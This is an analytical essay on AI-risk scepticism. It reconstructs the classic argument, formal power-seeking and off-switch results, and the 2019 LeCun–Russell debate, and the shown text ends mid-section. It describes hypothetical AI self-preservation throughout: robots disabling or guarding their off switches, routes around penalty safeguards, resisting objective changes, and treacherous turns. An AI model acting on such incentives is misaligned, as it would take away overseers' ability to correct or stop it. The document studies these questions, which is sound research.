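# Do AI researchers who dismiss AI risk reject the argument or the kind of agent it assumes?

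## The classic argument for AI risk and the agent it assumes

The classic argument for AI risk is that a highly capable machine pursuing a wrongly specified objective would resist correction and harm people. Its best-known proponents are the computer scientists Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. At worst, the harm would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Worry about that outcome helped start the field of AI alignment, whose researchers try to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

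Many other AI researchers reject the argument in public, usually briefly. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, likened worry about superhuman AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". It is hard to tell which part of the argument he was rejecting. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell took him to mean mainly that the danger is too far off to matter yet. Russell replied that people who spotted an asteroid due to hit in 2069 would not wait until 2068 to start work. He also took the remark to hint that nobody would attempt anything so foolish, and answered that researchers were already putting huge resources into more capable AI. Ng could equally have meant that the machine in the argument resembles nothing engineers build, or that nobody can reason usefully about a situation so remote. His remark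 does not dispute the reasoning itself, since overpopulation on Mars would be a real problem if it happened.

The distinction matters because a researcher who thinks the reasoning fails has no reason to reconsider when laboratories start selling AI agents, while one who thought the assumed agent was unrealistic does. People who study the dispute use "sceptics" for those who give AI catastrophe a low probability and "concerned" for those who give it a substantial one, with thresholds that vary between studies. These labels don't show why someone holds either view, and careful statements of the sceptics' reasons are scarce. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly publications that develop the sceptical position systematically, named a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception, and took its own material from popular media.

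### The argument in six premises

Proponents divide the argument in different ways. Their common ground comes to six premises:

1. People will build AI systems that outperform humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
2. Those systems will pursue objectives, choosing actions for their effect on some outcome in the world.
3. The objectives may be almost anything, however intelligent the system, and people find it hard to specify the ones they want.
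4. Most objectives give a system reason to keep itself running and to gain resources.
5. People will not manage to correct or stop such a system in time.
6. The result will be catastrophic.

Premise 2 describes the machine's agent architecture, meaning how engineers build and train a system to choose actions. This covers what the system optimises, if anything, over what horizon, and whether anyone can change its objective, but not the layout of its neural network. Part of premise 3 is also about architecture, because the difficulty of specifying an objective matters most when somebody must fix the objective in advance. Premise 4 depends on premise 2, since a system without objectives has no reason to protect or acquire anything. The remaining premises concern what people will build, how much power those systems will have and how the world will respond.

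Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, predicts that a robot meant only to play chess will resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers take great care. A robot without power can't play chess, so losing power is a very bad outcome by its own objective. The accompanying paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), attributes such tendencies to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", including neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. But the lecture defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, so the argument assumes a system that pursues a goal, whatever its components.

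Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The relevant part circulates as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky wrote that Omohundro's paper seemed to assume that an advanced AI would have goals, so that the disputed premise was "embedded in its very definition of AI".

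Omohundro also argued that powerful systems would "converge on a particular architecture" whatever they started from. For example, a system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without improving its position by its own standards, and a rival can exploit the loop. Markets and natural selection penalize such inconsistencies only where a competitor has found them, but a system able to rewrite itself would look for all of them and remove them. At the limit, it would behave like the rational agent of economics, with one consistent scale of value (a utility function) that it protects from change. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, was less convinced by a related claim about incoherent probabilities. He observed that an agent with such probabilities loses little if it expects no cunning bookmaker or declines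 to bet, and that it saves some effort. The Memphis example also begins with a system that already has preferences and can modify itself, so it gives no reason to think that a system without preferences would acquire them.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the fullest statement of the case, but two reconstructions of its argument don't list the assumption about design as a separate premise. The philosopher John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), takes three theses from the book's eighth chapter. They are that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that its goals could be almost anything, and that it would probably seek resources without limit. If these are true, and if human bodies are made of useful matter and humans live on resources the machine could use, then the machine could have both the power and the reason to do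 things that lead to extinction. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, mapped the book's argument and identified nearly the same three supporting claims. Both lists assume that a superintelligence has final goals, meaning things it pursues for their own sake, but only in the wording of other claims. Betz, for example, writes that all superintelligent systems would seek resources "no matter what their final goals". A critic working from either list therefore has no separate claim about design to reject. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, observed that studies of superintelligence typically treat the AI as a mind in a rational, utility-directed agent.

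Later versions of the argument state the assumption explicitly. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) restricts the argument to systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes agentic planning as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Strategically aware systems could use their models to answer questions such as what would happen if they tried to stop humans from turning them off, about as well as a person could. Carlsmith's first premise is that building such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, and his second is that people will have strong incentives to build them. A critic can deny either premise and still accept the rest of the argument.

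Russell goes further and blames the design itself. He uses the term "standard model" of AI for building machines to pursue a fixed, human-specified objective, and his article ends by demanding that researchers replace it. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, and he argues that this uncertainty makes them more deferential. So one of the argument's leading proponents thinks the danger comes from one kind of machine and that people could build another kind.

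### What orthogonality and convergence claim

Premises 3 and 4 have their own names. The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples are a superintelligence that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimals of pi for ever. Russell's more everyday example is that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be difficult in practice. The thesis implies that we can't assume a system will be benevolent just because it is intelligent, but it doesn't predict which goals a particular training method will produce.

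That requires the other half of premise 3, that people specify objectives badly. Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which induces tumours in every living person so that it can run more trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds this believable for a machine that must receive its goal as a simple hard-coded instruction, but much less so for one that understands human speech and morals. He gave the cancer task to the language model GPT-4o and asked whether it would infect everyone; it refused and gave the moral reasons. A reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do over months of unsupervised work. Russell's article also contains an answer to this objection. A machine may well know that its plan causes problems for people, but if its objective omits those problems, the knowledge will not change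 the plan. The two disagree first about the system's architecture. Thorstad pictures a system whose understanding of an instruction shapes what it then pursues, while Russell pictures one whose objective stays the same whatever it comes to understand.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give an agent the same sub-goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and resources, and Russell's coffee-fetching robot is the best-known illustration. The claim depends on the agent's goals and circumstances. The reason for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", and an agent among rivals of equal strength may not find expansion worthwhile. Even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips, and that maximises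 the expected value of its results, could go on acquiring resources after the thirty-second so that it can keep rechecking the count, provided checking doesn't use up anything it values. This example applies only to a maximiser, because a system that stops when the job looks done would not keep checking.

Premise 5 is a reply to what Russell calls perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, "we can always just switch it off". Russell replies that a superintelligent machine will have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. Bostrom makes a similar argument against relying on testing. Behaving well during tests helps a friendly machine and an unfriendly one equally, so a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly machine would behave well until human opposition no longer mattered. He calls the change in behaviour that follows a treacherous turn.

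### Four designs

The classic argument assumes a fixed-objective agent, a system that picks whatever actions best achieve one objective set in advance. Russell points out that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, works with any reward signal, so engineers who use it find the orthogonality thesis obvious. Danaher, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), notes that Bostrom has a strong kind of agent in mind, one whose final goals are "dynamically stable and overwhelming". He adds that Bostrom claims only that someone could program an agent this way.

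Tool AI is a system that answers or computes on request and pursues no goals of its own. Karnofsky introduced the term, with Google Maps as his model. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, with its likely consequences, for a person to use or ignore. Since most software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, Karnofsky thought the tool should be the default picture of advanced AI. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* objected that most software does not wait for approval. Cars, for example, adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. It also argued that a planner good enough to be worth consulting must choose what to tell the user, and needs some standard for choosing. In an example Yudkowsky borrows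 from a reader, somebody asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible, the program correctly reports that death is certain, and the patient commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, adds that a question-answering system might steer its users towards easy and useless questions.

The language models behind today's chatbots fit neither description well. Engineers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Then people, or other models, score its answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The classic argument needs the finished model to have an objective, which doesn't follow from its training having one. Even when a simple system seems to have an objective, it can be very different from the training objective.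 Thorstad recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a program to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, the program collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude error.

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, with access to software or other tools. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes how a user states an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding system carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Although Tarsney calls language models not particularly agentic on their own, the combined system behaves like an agent. It acts on the world as a fixed-objective agent does, but its objective is a sentence that the model has to interpret and the user can change.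 Tarsney cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini for the view that this makes such agents easier to align than agents produced by reinforcement learning, though he says the difficulty of alignment is currently unclear. He is more confident that people will keep making systems more agentic, because a machine that carries out complex plans unaided can replace paid work.

### Four kinds of rejection

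Some critics accept the kind of agent the argument assumes but deny that it would behave as predicted. Thorstad, for example, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The step from saying that power is useful to saying that agents will pursue it does look weaker than Omohundro made it sound. Still, the bank example works because a person has several goals that restrain one another. A machine with a single overriding objective would have no such restraints, so even this objection depends partly on assuming a different kind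 of agent. Thorstad partly concedes this when he concludes that technical assumptions about system architecture may play a major role in whether some of these arguments succeed.

Others reject the agent design that the argument assumes. They say the reasoning may hold for an agent with a fixed objective, but that nobody is building one, or nobody needs to. Karnofsky's criticism is of this kind.

A critic may also accept the reasoning and the kind of agent it assumes but reject another step in the argument. Russell reads Ng's Mars remark as a point about timing. Someone else might doubt that software could gain enough physical power to overcome humanity, or expect governments and engineers to respond before it did. Danaher's "safety test" objection is that thorough testing in a confined setting would catch a dangerous system before release, which is compatible with Bostrom's three theses.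 Thorstad mentions philosophers who would reject only the last premise, for instance because they see no loss in possible people never coming to exist.

The remaining objection is that long theoretical arguments about machines that do not exist are weak evidence, however sound each step looks. Danaher reports the charge as one of "armchair theorising" by people who pay too little attention to how engineers design and test real systems. He then gives a stronger reason for it than the critics did. If a machine may be hiding its intentions, no amount of good behaviour can rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might exist already. Danaher suspects that Bostrom would discount this possibility given enough reassuring evidence, but he does not find that qualification in the chapter. A researcher used to settling questions by experiment can fairly object to a hypothesis that good behaviour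 cannot rule out, even without being able to identify a false premise.

Earlier catalogues sort the objections differently. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) groups them under priorities, technical issues, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. These groups help readers find a reply to a given objection, but they don't show whether a technical objection is aimed at the inference, the design or the timetable.

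### A conditional test

We can separate most of these positions by asking critics whether they would accept the argument's conclusion if somebody did build a highly capable agent with one fixed and wrongly specified objective. A critic who says yes accepts the inference and must think that such a machine will not be built, or not soon. A critic who says no thinks that the inference fails, that people would stop the machine, or that it would lack the means to do much damage, and a follow-up question can find out which. A critic who replies that the question has no useful answer is objecting to the method. The question should assume only that the machine exists. If it also assumes that nobody can stop the machine, almost everyone will say yes, and the answers won't separate the positions.

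Karnofsky accepted the argument but questioned the need for the kind of agent it assumes. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that advanced AI in the form of an agent was dangerous, but thought it was unnecessary to build it that way. It is less clear what Omohundro's early audiences rejected. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, over an argument that his nine-year-old nephew could follow. The one sentence begins "If your goal is to play good chess" and concludes that you should try to avoid being turned off. Omohundro thought his listeners were rejecting that conclusion, but some of them may have been rejecting the assumption that an AI would have a goal in the first place.

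Suppose a researcher says, "Chatbots predict the next word; they don't want to take over the world." This invented but familiar kind of remark could mean three things. She may mean that a machine with a fixed objective would be dangerous but that chatbots are nothing like one, in which case she accepts the inference and rejects the design. Or she may believe that a machine would need an appetite for power to attempt a takeover, and that no machine will have one unless somebody puts it there. She would then deny that even a fixed-objective agent is dangerous and so reject the inference, as Yann LeCun appears to when he says that AI will lack destructive emotions unless people build them in. Or she may be talking only about this year's products and have no settled view about the next decade's. If a chatbot acquired tools and worked alone for a day, she would lose much of her reassurance if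 she held the first view, but none if she held the second.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and one wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This respondent denies that present methods will produce the machine in premise 1, but the answer doesn't show what they would expect if another approach produced it. Another respondent said the biggest misconception is that people who warn of catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

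## What the formal results require of the agent

Researchers have worked hardest to prove premise 4 of the classic argument, that most objectives give a system reason to keep itself running. They usually work with a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Each state has a numerical reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward on average.

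### The coffee robot

Russell described a very small process of this kind in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the transcript of a 2019 online exchange. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch it off first, and a button lets the robot switch off the person. Under the optimal policy, the robot presses the button, although nobody gave it a survival instinct or a wish for power. Yann LeCun replied that no sensible designer would leave safeguards out of the objective.

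A milder version with invented numbers shows what each of them had in mind. The coffee is worth 1, the person switches the robot off with probability 0.1, and the robot can disable its own switch for a penalty of 0.01. If it leaves the switch working, it gets the coffee nine times in ten and scores 0.90 on average. If it disables the switch, it scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. In general, disabling the switch scores higher whenever the penalty is less than the probability of a switch-off times the value of the coffee, here 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Russell could add that the probability may be "however small" because pressing his button carries no penalty. With a switch-off probability of 0.005, this robot would leave the switch alone.

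Now the designer adds a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch, which lowers the value of that option to 0.49, and the robot complies. But suppose the robot can also lock the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch. Locking the door reduces that option's value by 0.05, and the penalty doesn't apply to it.

| | Comply | Disable the switch | Lock the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
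| Penalty of 0.5 for disabling | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The designer can penalise locked doors too. The safeguard works once the penalties cover every route that loses the robot less than 0.1, but nobody can work out from the table how many such routes a clever robot would find. So two people can agree on every number in it and still disagree about whether designers would succeed.

### Three other designs

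The calculation assumes that the robot plans ahead to get the coffee, that getting it is the robot's only goal, and that the person is a hazard with a known probability, like a power cut. The result can be different for a robot with a different design.

Suppose that tampering with the switch takes the robot's first step and fetching the coffee takes its second, and that the robot multiplies second-step rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Complying scores 0.9γ and disabling scores γ − 0.01, so disabling scores higher only if γ is above 0.1. An agent that counts only the reward from its next step has a γ of 0, so it gets nothing for complying and −0.01 for disabling, and it leaves the switch alone. It also has no reason to set off for the coffee unless somebody rewards each step toward it. It would still disable the switch if doing so brought an immediate reward.

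Another design makes the robot unsure of its objective, as Russell recommends. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyses when this uncertainty is enough to make the robot let a person switch it off. The robot tries to serve the person's interests but doesn't know how much a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a score of 0, or announce its plan and wait for her decision. She knows what the action is worth to her and, if she is rational, allows it only when it benefits her.

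Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +1 and a 40% chance that it is worth −1. Acting at once scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Waiting scores 0.6 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. So the robot does better by leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible, provided that the person is rational.

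The robot defers because it is uncertain about the objective and treats the person's choice as evidence about it. Uncertainty alone would not be enough. In an ordinary decision process, an agent that can learn nothing more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain that the true function was the average of the possible ones. If the robot regarded a switch-off as a random event, waiting would never beat the better of its other two options.

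The result also depends on how often the person errs. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever the stakes, waiting scores 0.6 − *e*, so the robot waits as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the robot later becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting scores 0.98 and waiting scores 0.99 − *e*, so it bypasses the person if *e* is above 1%. With these payoffs, the robot defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

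*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, when the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. This makes uncertainty necessary but does not show that it is sufficient. The original game also assumes a robot that already aims at the person's good and lacks only the details, and building such a robot is a large part of the alignment problem.

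No theorem implies that a language model that has only learned to predict text will protect itself. If somebody describes the coffee robot's situation and asks the model to continue the story, the scores of 0.90 and 0.99 don't determine what it writes. If the robot complies in nine out of ten similar passages in the training text, the model will have it comply about nine times in ten. Self-protection is still possible, since the model can also imitate the many fictional machines that resist being switched off. The coffee calculation becomes relevant if further training, or the software around the model, makes the system choose actions for their results. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's trained models do this.

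### What "most objectives" means

The coffee robot example covers one objective, but premise 4 is about most objectives. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes "most" precise. It starts with any reward function, which assigns a number to each state, shuffles those numbers among the states in every possible way, and counts how many of the resulting functions favour each action.

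For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A sufficiently patient agent will head for the state worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards to the states, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to a state other than shutdown, so the best policy avoids shutdown. The theorem generalises this count. If the permanent states that one option leads to include a relabelled copy of those that another leads to, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways to assign them favour the first option as the second. Shutdown usually leads to one permanent state, while staying on leads to many. So in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid immediate death, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

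Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. With rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. The definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In one environment they construct, one route offers more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3, but is the better one for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

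The proofs cover optimal policies in a finite world that the agent observes completely. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent instead maximises only the reward at the next step, and every state draws its reward from the same distribution, the advantage of having more options disappears. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents following optimal policies would gather resources at others' expense, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so some shufflings of the rewards are much more likely than others.

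Thorstad challenges the counting. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland offers ten places to settle and the rest of the world offers three, then ten thirteenths of the shufflings favour Dreamland. Most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning used to predict that they would resist shutdown. One could object that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad sympathises with that reply, but points out that it gives up the counting used to reach the original conclusion.

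He also doubts that we can infer much from the shuffled objectives about an agent that has learned its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of shufflings that produce a criminal without making him more dangerous. I find no answer to this in the theorem, which does not model how an agent acquires its objective. Neither objection applies to the coffee calculation, because it concerns a single stated objective and doesn't count anything.

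### Gallow's random agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes. He first sets aside a more basic worry, that a machine might direct air traffic or write emails without wanting anything. He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could predict about its choices.

Like Thorstad, Gallow denies that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to hoard resources would delay her. He then proves that, in a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act. Over longer sequences of decisions, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires unchanged and choosing options that allow more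 choices later. A bias here means only that, given *n* options, Sia picks one of them more often than one time in *n*. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that these results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

The four-state example is consistent with both this result and that of Turner and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. Each destination, including shutdown, is best in 6 of the 24 shufflings, so any two are equally likely to be preferred. But three of the four destinations require the agent to stay on. Instrumental convergence is a claim about the first move, whether to stay on or shut down, so showing that complete plans are equally likely to be preferred does not refute it.

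Gallow accepts that having more later choices matters, but denies that this amounts to a drive to survive. In his example, an agent called Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a complete plan at random will probably play. The example depends on the safe option ending the game. When an agent has an off switch, staying on usually leaves it more later choices, so the same bias favours survival.

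Tarsney defends a limited form of convergence with a different model. Suppose an agent that survives could do nothing and get the same result its death would bring, or act and get other results. Then an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose survival than death. If survival widens its options in every direction, it will almost certainly choose survival, and it will accept some risk to do so. Tarsney admits that most real actions open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, so in many situations convergence predicts nothing. He expects it to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

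None of this determines the size of the incentive. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends convergence against Gallow, concedes that the direction of an incentive isn't enough to predict what an agent will do without knowing its size. The coffee robot's incentive to avoid the switch was 0.1, so it would comply if every way of avoiding the switch carried a penalty of 0.2. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about extinction. They argue that a country can seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care somewhat about people elsewhere.

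### Do capable systems have to be maximisers?

Gallow, Tarsney, and Turner and colleagues all prove results about agents that maximise something. Omohundro argued that capable systems will become such agents because inconsistent preferences waste resources, and coherence theorems are the formal version of his argument. They show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that breaks the rules of consistent preference can be led into a sure loss, and one that follows them behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky, among others, inferred that strong optimisation will eliminate agents that break the rules.

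Rohin Shah, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, objected in 2018 that coherence theorems do not show that capable systems must maximise a utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the same objection in 2023. Tarsney also doubts the inference, although his own proofs assume a maximiser.

Almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that always lets people switch it off maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it complies and 0 to every other. We therefore can't infer whether a machine will defend itself just from the fact that it can be described as a utility maximiser. Self-preservation follows only if the utility depends on something the robot is less likely to achieve once it is off, such as delivering coffee.

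A defender can reply that companies want results in the world, so their training will favour systems that care about results. That seems plausible to me, but it is a claim about engineering and markets that the theorems don't establish. The defender can also argue without the theorems. The coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch as long as it would give up a little for a better chance of coffee, even if its other preferences are inconsistent.

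Turner came to doubt that training produces the agents in his proofs. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It requires instead that changing some setting can redirect the system from one set of outcomes to a larger one. A rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A for 1 and B for the rest meets this condition, and five of its six settings lead to B. A rule that always chooses A fails it, so the result does not apply. A language-model agent seems to meet the condition in an everyday sense, because a user can redirect it with a new request. But the theorem concerns how many possible settings lead to each outcome, and users don't choose their requests at random.

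In May 2023 Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his online post about the original theorems, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said the post misrepresents what reward does in reinforcement learning, since a network trained with a reward need not end up pursuing it. He recommended the work on retargetability as more realistic. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that the mistaken picture of trained systems as reward maximisers had led him to spend thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems. He has not withdrawn the proofs, and his warning is about applying them to trained networks without first showing that those networks resemble the agents in the model.

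### What carries over to other systems

The reasoning behind the coffee robot applies to any system that chooses actions for their effect on a later result, if being switched off would make that result less likely and the system can prevent the switch-off and would lose less by doing so than by allowing it. The system does not have to plan optimally or keep the same objective forever. A language-model agent halfway through a task could meet these conditions with a goal that a user typed in an hour earlier. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off, though other things it values could outweigh that reason.

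Much of the rest of the classic argument depends on how the agent is designed. An agent will keep resisting correction only if people cannot easily revise its objective and it treats their intervention as an obstacle, learning nothing from it. It will acquire resources without limit only if it has a long time horizon and an objective that always leaves more to gain. Predicting that most advanced systems would behave this way also requires a premise about which objectives training produces, and the theorems assume one.

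So a researcher can say that nobody will build a machine like this without contradicting the mathematics. But the claim that a machine will resist being switched off only if its designers give it a survival instinct does contradict it, because the coffee robot has no such instinct and still disables its switch.

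## The 2019 exchange between Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell

On 26 September 2019, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". Female orangutans are very intelligent and don't seek dominance, while the males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun took such cases as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They worried more about AI weapons and lost jobs than about a takeover.

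Most of this is compatible with the classic argument. The orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and its defenders don't expect a machine to want power just because it is intelligent. The disagreement is over self-preservation. Evolution produced it in animals, but the article doesn't show that only evolution could. It never mentions instrumental convergence, which would give a machine a reason to stay switched on even without a survival instinct.

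LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and an argument followed in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. A commenter, Elliot Olds, wrote that he had never seen LeCun address instrumental convergence directly. He argued that an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market would resist a shutdown because being shut down would interfere with that goal. Russell then described his coffee robot. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, asked LeCun what he thought of Russell's point, and LeCun gave five numbered replies.

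### LeCun's five replies

LeCun first says that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, so you can turn it off then. This is only a partial objection to the inference, because he grants that the robot has the instinct until the coffee arrives, and in Russell's example the robot attacks before it has delivered anything. On LeCun's account, the danger ends when the coffee is delivered, but Olds's stock-market program has no such end point because it could always make more money. His reply therefore depends on designers giving machines tasks that end.

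LeCun then wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent and very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, meaning extra parts of the objective that penalise bad behaviour. Here he rejects the design of the machine in Russell's calculation and denies that anyone would build it, but he does not dispute the calculation itself.

LeCun's third reply, also about design, was that competent engineers would include a way to add new terms to the objective later, when the machine did something nobody had foreseen. He said education and laws do this for people. But a robot that is trying to fetch coffee has the same reason to prevent a change of objective as to prevent being switched off, since either makes it less likely to fetch the coffee. The engineers would therefore need a machine that accepts correction as well as a mechanism for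 correcting it. LeCun later added that AI systems would be much easier to control than people or companies because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, which is true as long as the machine doesn't prevent it.

LeCun's remaining two replies concern later steps in the argument. He wrote that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs make it vulnerable to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also wrote that a second machine, designed only to neutralise the dangerous one, would win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. Bengio, summarising the thread, described these defensive machines as military robots and took Russell's worry to be that they would carry weapons and could have badly specified objectives. LeCun answered that they would be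 more like a police force, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not humans.

LeCun denied that he had misunderstood instrumental convergence. He thought it would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were clever enough to design superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". The Scientific American article suggests, if read alone, that he rejects the inference. In the thread, he mostly accepts it for the machine Russell describes, but expects competent designers not to build that machine. If they did build it, he would still expect people to stop it.

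Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, commented that all five replies resemble existing lines of safety research, such as work on limited tasks and on machines that accept correction. He complained that each is much harder than it looks, and that LeCun was discouraging people from doing the work.

### Are instrumental sub-goals weak?

LeCun also objected to the inference on the ground that instrumental sub-goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do. He asked how else one could explain the lack of domination among non-social animals such as orangutans. If he were right, even a fixed-objective agent might be fairly safe, since almost any built-in restraint would outweigh its interest in survival.

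The formal models don't support this as a general rule. In those models, a sub-goal is worth as much as the part of the final objective it protects, so its strength varies with the situation. The orangutan example is weak evidence too, because a solitary animal may have little to gain from dominating others.

LeCun also used instrumental sub-goals elsewhere in the thread to explain how laws work. He said laws give people sub-goals such as "don't steal", which they adopt to avoid punishment. He considers this clumsier than changing an objective directly, so he isn't contradicting himself. But if a sub-goal adopted to avoid punishment is strong enough to keep most people from stealing, an instrumental sub-goal can be strong enough to matter in a machine.

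### Russell's answers

Zador doubted that attacking the person was the robot's best plan, because humans might retaliate or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. An all-powerful robot could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch.

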